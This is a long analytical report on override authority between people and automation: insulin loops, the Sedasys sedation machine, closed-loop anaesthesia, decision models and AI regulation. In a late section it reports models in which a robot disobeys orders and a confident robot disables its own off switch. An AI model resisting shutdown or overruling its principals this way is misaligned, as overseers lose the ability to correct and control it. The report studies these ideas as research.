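Announcing every meal to the system improves glucose control, but patients may weigh that benefit against other concerns because they do the daily work and bear most of the consequences. Someone who lives alone may reasonably choose a higher glucose target to reduce the risk of a low at night. Another person may stop announcing meals and accept two fewer hours a day in the target range to stop thinking about carbohydrates. A pilot has no such right to accept a worse average result, because the passengers would share the risk.

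Some evidence suggests that the relief is real. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, adults who tried a fully closed loop described being "on holiday from diabetes". Their questionnaires showed no significant change in distress, but fewer than 20 people completed them. Wilkinson and de Bock (2023), in *Analysis of "Hybrid Closed Loop Using a Do-It-Yourself Artificial Pancreas System"*, argue that care benefits when patients have the power to make their own decisions.

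Letting people accept somewhat worse glucose control can improve the average across all users if it keeps more of them on the system. If a demanding system added 10 percentage points of time in range but half its users gave up, the average gain would be 5 points. An easier system that added only 7 points but kept 90% of its users would average a gain of 6.3. The 670G's dropout rates suggest that losing users to a demanding system is a realistic concern.

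The case for patient choice has limits. The damage from high glucose appears years later, and a teenager may give it too little weight. Parents choose for young children, who bear the consequences. Severe low glucose while driving can also kill other people. These are good reasons to set bounds on glucose targets and to warn patients about lows, but they do not justify requiring everyone to aim for the best average glucose. Some patients also accept poor control only because they are exhausted, and would be better served by a system that requires less work from them.

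### Loops without meal announcements

Researchers and the charity Breakthrough T1D published a consensus definition of a fully closed loop in October 2026. Such a system must work without requiring users to announce meals or exercise (Isaacs, 2026, *Diabetes Dialogue*). The definition sets three classes, which require glucose to stay between 70 and 140 mg/dL for more than 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, and below 54 mg/dL for less than 1%. Patients' own reports of distress and quality of life carry equal weight. The highest tier, class 1a, also requires a 30-minute exercise test without very low glucose. *Why Exercise Testing Matters for Fully Closed-Loop Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (HCPLive, 2026) links this requirement partly to the fear of low glucose that keeps many people from exercising.

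When users don't announce meals, an algorithm has to infer them from glucose readings. Setting it to detect meals sooner causes more false detections, each of which can trigger a dose of insulin the user doesn't need. *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery*, a systematic review, found that more sensitive detection did not reliably improve time in range and could increase the risk of low blood glucose. Fully automated systems did better than hybrid ones in some studies and no better or worse in others. Systems based on neural networks are now in phase 3 trials, but it is uncertain how quickly they adapt when a person's activity changes from day to day.

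HCPLive's *What Would a Fully Closed-Loop System Do for Type 1 Diabetes?* (2026) reports that the consensus also accepts that some patients may still want to dose for meals themselves. Announcing a meal would then be a right instead of a duty. In the Vivera trial, people who announced meals only when they wished got about a third of the benefit of announcing every meal.

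## Automated sedation and anaesthesia

A sedated patient can't overrule the machine as an insulin pump user can, so the machine and a clinician have to share authority over the dose. Slightly too much propofol, a common anaesthetic, can turn light sedation into general anaesthesia and stop the patient's breathing, and there is no antidote. The drug's US label therefore restricts its use to doctors and nurses trained to give general anaesthesia.

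Ethicon Endo-Surgery, a Johnson & Johnson company, built a machine called Sedasys so that a gastroenterologist and a nurse could give propofol without an anaesthetist during colonoscopy and upper endoscopy (passing a camera down the throat).

### One-way authority

The clinician chose a dose rate, and Sedasys delivered it while measuring the patient's blood oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested responsiveness by sounding a tone and vibrating a handset, which the patient had to squeeze in response. *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the US regulator FDA's account of its review, describes how the machine used these measurements.

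| Situation | What Sedasys did |
|---|---|
| Oxygen or breathing began to fall | Paused the infusion, then resumed at a lower rate once the patient recovered |
| Oxygen became very low or breathing stopped | Stopped the infusion until the clinician restarted it |
| Blood pressure or heart rate became abnormal | Sounded an alarm and left the dose alone |
| Clinician asked for a higher rate | Allowed one increase every three minutes, and limited it according to the patient's responsiveness |

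Sedasys can reduce the dose by itself, but only the clinician can increase it. This one-way authority suits sedation because one kind of error is much worse than the other. If the machine stopped the drug needlessly, the patient might feel some discomfort, but if it failed to stop the drug when necessary, the patient might suffocate.

The clinician could still get around the machine by pressing a button for an extra dose. Sedasys enforced a 90-second wait between these doses, but if the patient had stopped breathing, it only gave a warning. Each extra dose took 10 to 30 seconds and contained more propofol than the infusion would deliver in three minutes at the highest starting rate. In the main trial, clinicians used the button in 77% of colonoscopies, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol.

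Over a quarter of the drug was subject only to a soft limit when the patient stopped breathing. A soft limit has some justification, because a breathing alarm can be false and a patient in pain may need more sedation. But a hard limit until someone had checked the patient would probably have done little harm.

### The main trial

In 2007, researchers at eight centres randomly assigned 1,000 patients to Sedasys or to the usual sedation with midazolam and an opioid. Nurses without training in general anaesthesia gave the drugs in both groups.

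| | Sedasys | Usual sedation |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen below 90% for over 15 seconds | 7% | 16% |
| No breathing for over 30 seconds | 36% | 35% |
| Sedation deeper than intended | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Average recovery time after colonoscopy | 2.7 minutes | 6.3 minutes |

The trial's main measure combined how often, how far and for how long patients' oxygen saturation fell. Sedasys did significantly better on this measure for colonoscopy but not for upper endoscopy. Much of this benefit may have come from extra oxygen rather than better control of the drug. Both groups received at least 2 litres of oxygen a minute, but Sedasys automatically raised the flow to 8 litres when saturation fell below 96%, and to 12 litres at 88%. Patients stopped breathing about equally often in both groups, which fits this explanation.

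Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System* (2013) advertised that the device "Reduces risks associated with oversedation". This claim is defensible for low oxygen, but 12 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 in the other group. If the two methods were equally likely to cause this, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven.

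No Sedasys patient died or was hospitalised, but with only 496 patients in that group, the true rate of such events could still have been as high as about one in 165. The trial also did not compare Sedasys with propofol given by an anaesthetist, the alternative anaesthetists had in mind.

### Refusal and approval

An FDA advisory panel voted 8–2 in 2009 for approving Sedasys with conditions, but the agency rejected it in 2010. Citeline's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* reports that groups representing anaesthesiologists had raised safety concerns. The FDA's own reasons were that it thought the cases of deep sedation were a reason not to let more kinds of staff give propofol, and that nobody had tested whether the company's proposed training kept patients safe.

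The company then won permission to use a rare appeal process, according to The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod*. The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, but only for adults who were healthy or had mild disease. A trained team member had to manage the sedation and do nothing else during the procedure, and an anaesthetist had to be on site for emergencies.

The FDA made a person responsible for watching the machine, a task Bainbridge had warned that people do badly. This may have been less of a problem for sedation, because procedures in the early studies took about seven minutes on average, well short of the half-hour after which attention fades. But someone who watched one procedure after another all day might still become less alert.

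The company could have the on-site requirement lifted by passing two further studies. One, with 866 patients, would fail if staff were confirmed to have failed to respond to a single alarm. If there were 500 alarms and staff had a 99.9% chance of responding correctly to each, the study would still fail about 40% of the time. The other, with 7,430 patients, would fail if anaesthetists had to rescue two of them. Even if patients needed rescue only once in 10,000 procedures, the study would fail about one time in six.

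These tests were demanding, but they measured what the safety case depended on. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond correctly to a false MCAS activation, while the FDA wanted evidence that nurses would respond to alarms.

### Why Sedasys failed

Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics*, a review that discusses it among failed innovations, suggests that such products may fail because of problems with safety, anaesthetic quality or finances.

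Safety alone does not convincingly explain why Sedasys left the market. The FDA still lists the approval in its database of follow-up studies, now under Scott Laboratories, so the regulator does not seem to have forced the machine off the market. In February 2016 the FDA approved changes to how the software handled false oxygen readings, according to a copy of the record on Beudamed, a device database. False readings may have been a nuisance, but the company was evidently still trying to improve the machine.

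The economic explanation is stronger. Citeline estimated the potential US market at 15 million procedures. The main saving would have come from doing without an anaesthetist, but every site had to have one available. A large hospital could share one anaesthetist among several rooms, but a small clinic that employed none could not use Sedasys. Hospitals still needed anaesthetists for sicker patients and for anyone who required deep sedation, which Sedasys was not allowed to provide.

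Anaesthetists had a financial interest in opposing Sedasys, but they also knew the dangers of propofol, and the FDA shared some of their concerns. Doctors who used Sedasys in the trial rated their satisfaction at about 92 out of 100, compared with 76 for the usual sedation. Sedasys probably failed because the safety conditions made it less profitable and removed much of the reason to buy it. Resistance from anaesthetists probably did most damage by encouraging those conditions, though no one has clearly separated the causes.

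### Closed loops for surgery

One-way authority does not work for general anaesthesia, because reducing the dose is not always safe. Too much anaesthetic can lower blood pressure dangerously, while too little can let the patient move or wake up during surgery. A closed-loop system therefore needs authority to both raise and lower the dose.

Most experimental systems use the bispectral index, or BIS. A sensor on the forehead records the brain's electrical activity (EEG), and software converts it into a number from 0 to 100, with lower numbers indicating deeper anaesthesia. The anaesthetist sets a target, often 50, and a controller changes the propofol rate when the index moves away from it.

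As with insulin, the controller has to allow for delays in both the sensor and the drug. If the index reads 60 and the controller keeps adding propofol until it reads 50, the drug already in the body will push the index below 50. *Robotic Anesthesia* describes a system called CLADS, which adjusts the infusion rate using the distance from the target, the time since the infusion began and both delays.

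The index measures anaesthesia only indirectly, and other electrical signals can distort it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), a guide for manufacturers, lists patient movement, muscle relaxants and electrocautery (the use of electric current to cut tissue or stop bleeding) as sources of error. Activity in the forehead muscles can make the index too high, and the controller would then give more propofol to a patient who was already deeply anaesthetised. A muscle relaxant removes that activity and can make the index too low. The controller might then reduce the propofol while the patient was waking up, paralysed and unable to alert anyone.

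A loop that controls anaesthetic gas avoids part of this problem, because a sensor can measure the gas directly in the patient's breath. The FDA's *Et Control* describes such a system, which the agency approved for a General Electric anaesthesia machine in March 2022. The anaesthetist sets targets for exhaled oxygen and anaesthetic, and the software adjusts the supply but can't determine whether the targets suit the patient.

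American practice remains cautious about automating intravenous drugs. According to TopMedTalk's *ANESTHESIOLOGY® 2026* (2026), an October podcast, the FDA still has not approved target-controlled infusion, which is common in other countries. In this method, a pump calculates the infusion rate needed to reach a chosen drug concentration in the body, without feedback from the brain.

In Japan, the commercial system AsisTIVA controls propofol together with a painkiller and a muscle relaxant. *The Development of an Automated Fluid Infusion Management System to Prevent Hypotension*, a trial of 79 patients published in December 2025, used AsisTIVA for the anaesthesia and tested automating the patients' fluids as well. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* (Castañeda, Orozco-López and colleagues, 2026) still lists differences between patients, the choice of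 target and clinical use among the open problems.

### Better control and better outcomes

Closed loops are good at holding the index near its target. *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"* (Eichhorn, 2026) describes a review of 17 trials with 1,898 patients. Automated systems increased the time the index stayed within 10 units of its target by 17.6%. They also reduced the time patients spent too deeply anaesthetised, with the index below 40, without increasing the time above 60.

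The monitor alone does not explain this advantage. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) randomly assigned 180 patients to automatic or manual control, both guided by BIS. The automatic system did better on the main measure, a score for how closely and steadily the index followed its target.

This kind of measure favours the machine, because the controller's only task is to keep the index near the target. If the index is wrong, the controller can score perfectly while giving the wrong dose. Even when the index is right, keeping it closer to the target may do little for the patient. Gu, Hao and colleagues (2024) note in *Effectiveness Assessment of Bispectral Index Monitoring Compared with Conventional Monitoring* that studies conflict on whether BIS monitoring helps.

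Other outcomes show smaller or less certain benefits. The review that Eichhorn summarises found that closed loops let doctors remove the breathing tube sooner, but it found no difference in the use of propofol or of drugs to raise blood pressure. *Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, found that patients recovered from propofol only 1.3 minutes sooner, and it rated the certainty of the evidence for most outcomes as low or very low. *Hemodynamic stability of closed loop anesthesia systems* pooled 20 studies and found that heart rate and blood pressure stayed in range for longer. That could prevent complications, but a patient would not notice the stability itself after waking up.

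The trials are also too small to measure rare harms. If one patient in 1,000 were aware during surgery, the 17 trials together would include about two such patients, too few to show whether automation prevents or causes awareness. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* (Hureau, Caillau and colleagues, 2025), a trial of automatic painkiller doses in burn surgery, enrolled only 52 adults between 2018 and 2022.

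Closed loops seem to control the index better than anaesthetists do, and may slightly speed up recovery. This is a good reason to study them further, but it does not yet show that they make surgery safer.

### Taking over from the machine

When a closed-loop device detects a fault and stops normal operation, it enters what the FDA's 2023 guidance calls a fallback mode. If a sensor comes loose, the device might alert the clinician and continue the drug at a preset rate. This gives the clinician some time, but the preset rate may be wrong for the patient, and stopping the drug instead could let the patient wake up.

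The FDA tells manufacturers to allow for the clinician's reaction time when a device switches from automatic to manual control, and to show how much drug the device has given, the patient's recent vital signs and the reason for the switch. Before automatic control resumes, the device should prompt the clinician to enter any drug given by hand. Otherwise it might calculate the next dose as if that drug were not in the body.

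Clinicians are especially likely to have to take over when the patient is least stable. Heavy bleeding can reduce blood flow to the brain, which changes the EEG. The anaesthetist may give drugs to raise blood pressure, while the surgeon uses electrocautery to stop the bleeding. The FDA lists all of these as possible influences on the signal, so the index may become unreliable just as the patient deteriorates. The co-pilots of Air France 447 likewise had to take over when their instruments were least reliable. Automated gas systems switch themselves off when measurements become unsafe, according to TopMedTalk. This prevents the machine from continuing in conditions it cannot handle, but a clinician who has only been watching must then manage the most difficult part of the operation.

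A closed loop can also hide a patient's deterioration until late. Suppose a device raises the dose of a blood-pressure drug as a patient bleeds. The pressure stays normal, so its alarm does not sound, although an anaesthetist adjusting the drug by hand would have noticed the growing need for it. When the device reaches its maximum dose, the pressure falls, and the clinician has less time to find the cause. Bainbridge warned against automation that compensates for a fault until the fault is beyond control. The FDA recommends that devices display current and past doses and warn the clinician when the device is nearing its limits. The warning should come while the clinician can still raise the dose.

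The guidance also warns that clinicians may lose awareness of the patient's condition and, eventually, their skill. An anaesthetist who has adjusted the dose by hand for an hour knows how strongly that patient responds to it, whereas one who has watched a machine has to work this out from the display, possibly in an emergency. Anaesthetists would also get little practice at taking over. If a closed-loop system handed over control in one operation in 200, an anaesthetist with 500 cases a year would take over only two or three times a year.

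The FDA suggests simulations in which trainees experience automation failures and their own complacency. If a manufacturer relies on the user to recognise an unsafe condition and intervene, the agency wants test results showing that this is adequate protection. These recommendations are sensible but not binding. None of the outcomes in Eichhorn's summary measures how well clinicians took over, so the case for closed loops rests mostly on how they perform while they are working. Researchers could test handovers safely by disconnecting the sensor during simulated operations and comparing anaesthetists who had been watching a closed loop with others who had adjusted the dose themselves.

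## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases differ in how long the operator has to act, what the operator can check the machine against, and who suffers if the machine or the operator wrongly prevails. The table entries are simplified, because most cases involve several machines.

| Case | Time to decide | Evidence independent of the machine | Can the machine detect its own bad inputs? | Can errors be undone? | Form of override | Who bears the harm | Main error |
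|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight-envelope limits | Seconds | Other instruments, view outside | Often, by comparing sensors | With enough height | None on an Airbus in normal law; force or a switch on a Boeing 777 | Everyone on board | Unclear |
| Flight computers with bad data | Seconds to minutes | Other instruments | Not in time | Lost height can; injuries cannot | Switching off data units | Everyone on board | Missed overrides, then false ones under the new procedure |
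| Original MCAS | Seconds to minutes | The other pilot's instruments | No | Only early on | Trim and cutout switches | Everyone on board | Missed or incomplete overrides |
| Collision avoidance (TCAS) | About five seconds | Some: sight, the controller | Does not know of planned level-offs | Only until the aircraft meet | Ignoring the advisory | People on both aircraft | False overrides |
| Diagnostic and prescribing support | Minutes to days | The patient | Rarely | Often, if someone follows up | Dismissing the advice | The patient | False overrides, except of crude alerts |
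| Image and ECG reading | Minutes to days | Little beyond the same image or trace | Rarely | Sometimes, at a later check | Reporting a different finding | The patient | Missed overrides |
| Infusion pumps | Seconds to minutes | The order, the patient | Cannot detect a wrong drug | Partly | Confirming a dose or leaving the drug library | The patient | Unclear from pump records |
| Insulin delivery | Minutes to hours | Meals, exercise, illness | Partly | Sugar corrects most lows | Correction dose, false meal, manual mode | Mostly the user | Users giving up the system |
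| Sedation and anaesthesia | Seconds to minutes | The patient, other monitors | Partly | The drug must wear off | Extra dose, stopping, manual control | The patient | Too little evidence |

Whether false or missed overrides are the main error seems to depend largely on what happens if the operator does nothing. A pilot who ignores a TCAS advisory has overridden it, and false overrides are common. MCAS kept acting until a pilot stopped it, and the crews that crashed did not stop it in time. A printed ECG diagnosis is only advice, but it stays on the page unless a doctor changes it. This pattern is tentative, partly because researchers who study image reading often insert wrong outputs on purpose, which makes missed overrides easier to find than false ones.

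### When an override right reduces losses

Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of its decisions. The operator overrides it with probability h when it is wrong and f when it is right. An uncorrected machine error causes a loss Lm, and a false override causes a loss Lo. Assume for now that a justified override avoids the whole loss.

If nobody can override the machine, the expected loss per decision is e·Lm. If the operator can, missed overrides cost e·(1 − h)·Lm and false overrides cost (1 − e)·f·Lo. Subtracting one total from the other shows that the right helps when

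e·h·Lm > (1 − e)·f·Lo

Suppose an operator catches half of the machine's errors (h = 50%) and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct decisions (f = 10%), and both kinds of error do equal harm. If the machine is wrong 20% of the time, the right to override helps, because it prevents 10 errors per 100 decisions and adds 8. If the machine is wrong only 5% of the time, the right prevents 2.5 errors per 100 decisions and adds 9.5, so it does more harm than good. It would help in that case only if a machine error did more than 3.8 times as much harm as a wrong override.

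| Machine's error rate | How many times worse a machine error must be for the right to help |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 3.8 |
| 1% | 20 |
| 0.1% | 200 |

An override right can therefore be justified even when the machine is accurate, if the machine's errors are catastrophic and needless overrides do little harm. Airbus's procedure for switching off data units probably meets both conditions, because a dive that pilots cannot stop may be thousands of times worse than a needless switch to alternate law.

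Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed a similar test for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It considers how often each misses failures or raises false alarms, the harms and benefits of their decisions, and how common failures are.

The experiments that Berger and colleagues pooled give rough values for the formula. People overrode the AI's advice about 45% of the time when it was wrong and 18% of the time when it was right. At the AI's error rate of 23%, the right to override would have helped only if an AI error did at least a third more harm than a false override.

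Hospitals rarely know e, h and f, but they can use a simpler version of the test that needs only p, the share of overrides that were correct. The right to override helps when p/(1 − p) is greater than Lo/Lm. Reviewers judged 12% of outpatient overrides of kidney alerts appropriate, so the right would help there only if obeying a wrong alert were more than seven times as harmful as dismissing a correct one, which is hard to believe.

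Allergy alerts are at the other extreme. AHRQ PSNet (2019), a patient-safety site, summarises a study of more than 150,000 allergy warnings in which clinicians overrode about 80% and reviewers judged over 96% of the overrides appropriate. At 96%, overriding does more good than harm overall unless wrongly overriding an alert is more than 24 times as harmful as obeying a wrong one. A severe allergic reaction could easily be that much worse than taking a different antibiotic, so even this record does not justify letting doctors dismiss every allergy alert. A hospital might reasonably restrict overrides more tightly for patients with a history of severe reactions.

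It is often too generous to assume that a justified override avoids the whole loss. If it avoids only a share r, the left side of the formula becomes e·h·r·Lm. The Ethiopian Airlines crew did override MCAS, but too late to save the aircraft, so r was zero.

### What the formula omits

The formula treats h as fixed, but h tends to fall when the machine and the operator make the same mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 online participants with GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model now well out of date, on tasks that included answering factual questions and detecting deception. The AI was wrong on about 31% of the questions, but only 8.9% of all questions were ones that the AI got wrong and people got right. Even if people had overridden the AI in every such case, they would have corrected less than a third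 of its errors.

The researchers then took the questions on which the AI was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28% to 38%, about the same as the AI's alone. Nearly all of the gain came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not improve significantly when the AI was wrong. Showing people less may work better. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) found that people checking facts relied too much on an AI that showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, but trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

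Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, modelled what happens when a person and an AI draw on some of the same evidence. They assumed that the person counts the shared evidence twice, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did. When little evidence is shared, even a weak AI's advice helps. With a moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and advice from a stronger one makes them better. With a large overlap, advice never helps, so the person should decide alone until the AI is good enough to decide alone. In all three cases the AI should eventually decide by itself, but only because the model assumes that AI improves while people never learn to use it better.

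The value of h can also change over time. If operators lose skill, as Bainbridge expected, a value measured when a hospital installs a system may be too high five years later. An operator who sees the results of past overrides may instead improve, as some insulin users do.

Responsibility and personal choice are harder to put into the formula. If a hospital blames doctors for an AI's errors, it has some duty to let them prevent such errors, even if doctors who can override the AI make more errors in total. A patient with diabetes may value choosing a glucose target even if the algorithm would choose a healthier one. The formula could include that value as a negative loss, but someone would have to decide how much it is worth, and the patient is probably the best person to do that.

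### Models of who should hold authority

The break-even formula also assumes that people try equally hard whether or not they have the final say. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, dropped that assumption. In their model, an employer lets either a worker or an AI make the final choice among several options whose value nobody knows at first. The AI identifies the employer's best option with a known probability. The worker can find out which options are good by making an effort they would rather avoid, but the option they then prefer may be worth less to the employer. Whoever has authority acts on their own finding if they have one, and otherwise follows the other's recommendation.

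Workers try harder when they have authority, because their effort is wasted when the AI decides. Suppose the AI finds the best option half the time, while the worker finds a good one 75% of the time with authority and 50% without it. If the worker's choice is as good for the employer as the AI's, worker authority produces a good result 87.5% of the time and AI authority 75%. But if the worker's choice is worth only 60% as much to the employer as the AI's, the AI should decide. The two arrangements are equally good for the employer when the worker's choice is worth 75% as much as the AI's.

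The model also implies that an employer may do better with a less reliable AI, because workers are tempted to stop trying when the AI is very good. This could happen in a clinic, but it would be a poor reason to install a less reliable stall warning in an aircraft. In the basic model, the AI either finds the best option or reports nothing, so it is never confidently wrong. The model is therefore useful for understanding effort, but much less so for understanding missed overrides, which caused much of the harm in the cases above.

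Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, asked when a machine should refuse an order. In their model, a person and a robot want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is. The robot can learn about it from the person's orders, which can be mistaken. A robot that acts on its best estimate of what the person wants does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the person makes, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the more slowly it learns.

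These results hold only if the robot has a correct model of what the person might want. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. A robot whose model included those things plus some irrelevant ones obeyed more often and still did better than the fully obedient robot. Milli and colleagues proposed a trial period in which the robot obeys every order while checking whether it would have done the same based on its model. If it would often have disobeyed even a person's first order, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They concluded that robots should eventually judge orders for themselves, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

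Milli and colleagues' robot resembles an Airbus overriding a pull on the stick more than a doctor rejecting advice. The features missing from the robot's model resemble the broken leg that Meehl's equation left out. But conflicts between pilots and flight computers are rarely about goals, since neither the pilot nor the designer wants a stall. They are about facts, such as whether the aircraft is close to a stall, and a pilot can be wrong about those too. Milli and colleagues' model fits insulin delivery better, because the algorithm has less information than the patient about what the patient wants.

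Authority can also depend on how much time remains. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, considered an engine-failure alert during take-off. The pilot should normally stop below a speed called V1 and continue above it, but has only one or two seconds to decide. The alert may be false, and the pilot may misread the situation or hesitate. Inagaki compared expected losses and found that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. In between, the answer depends on the circumstances. A clearer display that tells the pilot "Go" or "Abort" helps, but in experiments decisions were less accurate with it than when authority was transferred to the computer.

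### Rules that fail on some of the cases

Lack of time is a good reason to let a machine act first, but it justifies a hard limit, which the operator cannot override, only if the machine can also recognise bad data quickly. Speed helps in stall protection because a computer can find the limit faster than a startled pilot. MCAS also acted within seconds, and pilots could not stop it by pulling back, so its speed worked against them when its only sensor failed. The F-16's ground-collision system has even less time to act, yet a pilot can still override it.

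Another plausible rule, that the operator should prevail by pushing hard enough, works only if engineers design the machine to give way to force, as on the 777 and the revised MAX. Inagaki describes an Airbus A300-600R that crashed at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994 after the pilot accidentally set the autopilot to abandon the landing. The pilot tried to descend without properly cancelling the mode. The autopilot countered the pilot's force as if it were a disturbance, and both inputs grew stronger.

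A third candidate, letting operators override whenever they have independent evidence, would have permitted the Tupolev crew's override at Überlingen. The crew had independent evidence from a controller with radar, and following it killed them. Independent evidence helps only if it is good enough, and in a coordinated system the operator also has to consider what others will do.

It sometimes makes sense to split a decision between a person and a machine even when one of them performs better overall. An insulin algorithm usually calculates doses better than the patient, but the patient knows when they will eat. The latest data also favour splitting the work. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to update their earlier meta-analysis with 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two did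 better alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this is only a correlation, and tasks that are easy to divide may also be easier to do together.

### Overriding one action and switching the system off

In several cases, operators could reject one action only by disabling much more. The MAX's cutout switches disabled the electric trim along with MCAS, and nurses who needed a dose above a hard limit had to give up every dose check for that infusion. By contrast, when a pump lets a nurse confirm one high dose, its checks still apply to the next.

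Overriding an action makes sense if that action is probably wrong, but switching off the system makes sense only if the operator would also do better without it afterwards. Suppose a machine is right 99% of the time and the operator 90%. An operator who switches it off after one random error should expect ten errors over the next 100 decisions instead of one. But if the error came from a frozen sensor, the machine may be wrong every time until someone fixes the sensor, and overriding each action separately would be exhausting. The Lufthansa crew faced this situation and held the stick back for nearly an hour.

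Operators need the power to override a single output and the power to stop the system, along with enough information to tell a single error from a persistent fault. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) points out that the EU's AI Act lists these powers separately. To stop a system safely, operators also need something to replace it. A pilot can switch off an autopilot and fly by hand, but an anaesthetist who stops a closed-loop system must already know what dose to give next.

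Unlike the machines in these cases, the robot in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) chooses whether to let a person switch it off. It can act at once and disable its off switch, or leave the switch alone and let the person decide. If the robot is certain that its goal is right, it gains nothing by waiting and loses whenever the person stops it by mistake. If it is uncertain, the person's decision gives it useful information.

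For example, suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad one is worth −1, and the person misjudges 10% of each kind. If the robot is 80% sure that its action is good, acting is worth 0.60 on average and waiting is worth 0.70, so it leaves the switch alone. At 95%, acting is worth 0.90 and waiting 0.85, so it disables the switch. This is the break-even formula with the robot's own estimate of its error rate in place of e. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) makes the same point about a robot that is very sure what people want and knows that they are irrational.

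A faulty machine's estimate of its own error rate may also be wrong. The computers on Qantas 72 treated a false angle of attack as valid. A machine that used such data to decide whether its crew could intervene would have blocked them when they most needed to. A person or an independent monitor should therefore judge whether a shutdown is justified.

### Rare faults and selected cases

The formula is only as accurate as its inputs, and nobody knows those well for rare faults. Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation, and one recovered, which is consistent with any value of h from about 1% to 91%.

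Accidents are also a biased sample. Investigators study a missed override in detail if the aircraft crashes, while a crew who override correctly may file a short report that nobody reads. The ATSB identified two other flights on which a data unit failed much as it did on Qantas 72, and neither aircraft pitched down. Anyone who knew only about Qantas 72 would overestimate how dangerous the fault was. A machine that prevents a stall may leave no record, which makes hard limits look worse than they are. Manufacturers' counts of lives saved can overstate the benefit.

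Simulators can provide some of the missing data. Testing about 100 crews, far more than will ever meet most of these faults in flight, would be enough to estimate h to within ten percentage points. The tests have to reproduce the whole emergency, including any simultaneous alerts. After the MAX crashes, the NTSB warned that the FAA's guidance on how pilots respond to failures did not adequately account for several alerts at once. Even a realistic test may overestimate h, because pilots in a simulator expect something to go wrong.

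## Override rights for AI systems that outperform their users

AI regulators usually give a person the power to override the system. They less often ask for evidence that the person will use that power well, although accidents and trials in aviation and medicine suggest that ensuring this is harder than granting the power.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "high-risk" AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or assess credit. Companies must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice faults and interpret their output. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output in any case, and to stop the system in a safe state. They must also stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. For systems that recognise faces at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match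 before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

The original MCAS was not AI, but it would have failed this test in two ways. Most pilots did not know it existed, and stopping it did not leave the Ethiopian Airlines aircraft in a safe state.

Article 14 is less suited to machines that people should rarely override. An Airbus in normal law does not let the pilot disregard the stall limit in a particular case. The Act requires only oversight that is appropriate and proportionate, so a regulator could still allow a hard limit, but its starting assumption is that a veto makes a system safer. Under the break-even formula, a veto does so only if people use it correctly often enough, and Article 14 sets no test for whether they do. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since physicians' attitudes to AI did not predict whether they followed its wrong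 labels.

These duties do not apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July moved the date for many systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). According to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026), high-risk AI embedded in products has until 2 August 2028. Diagnostic software that counts as a medical device would normally fall in this second group.

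### The FDA's test

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check software helps determine whether the FDA regulates it as a medical device. The FDA's January guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), lists four conditions software must meet to avoid device regulation. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs. It must work from ordinary medical information and support a health professional's decision without replacing it. The professional must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

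A drug-interaction alert can meet these conditions, but a program that reads mammograms or advises patients directly cannot. The FDA also considers urgency. It would not enforce the device rules against a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests, but it would if the program predicted an event in the next 24 hours. The agency reasons that automation bias increases when people have no time to consider other information. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA still has not explained which decisions count as time-critical.

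Excluding urgent decisions fits the experience of aircraft crews, who rarely had time to check a computer's reasoning. But the test requires only that clinicians be able to review the advice, not that they do so or get better results when they do. The FDA says only that developers may "in some cases" need to test how people use the software. It was stricter with Sedasys, where it wanted evidence that staff responded to real alarms. And if the software is much better than the clinicians using it, they may miss its mistakes even when they can see its reasons. Explanations did not help the expert dermatologists in the studies that Berger and colleagues pooled.

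### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing down how much authority a user keeps. Its March 2024 guidance sets out a scale of user authority.

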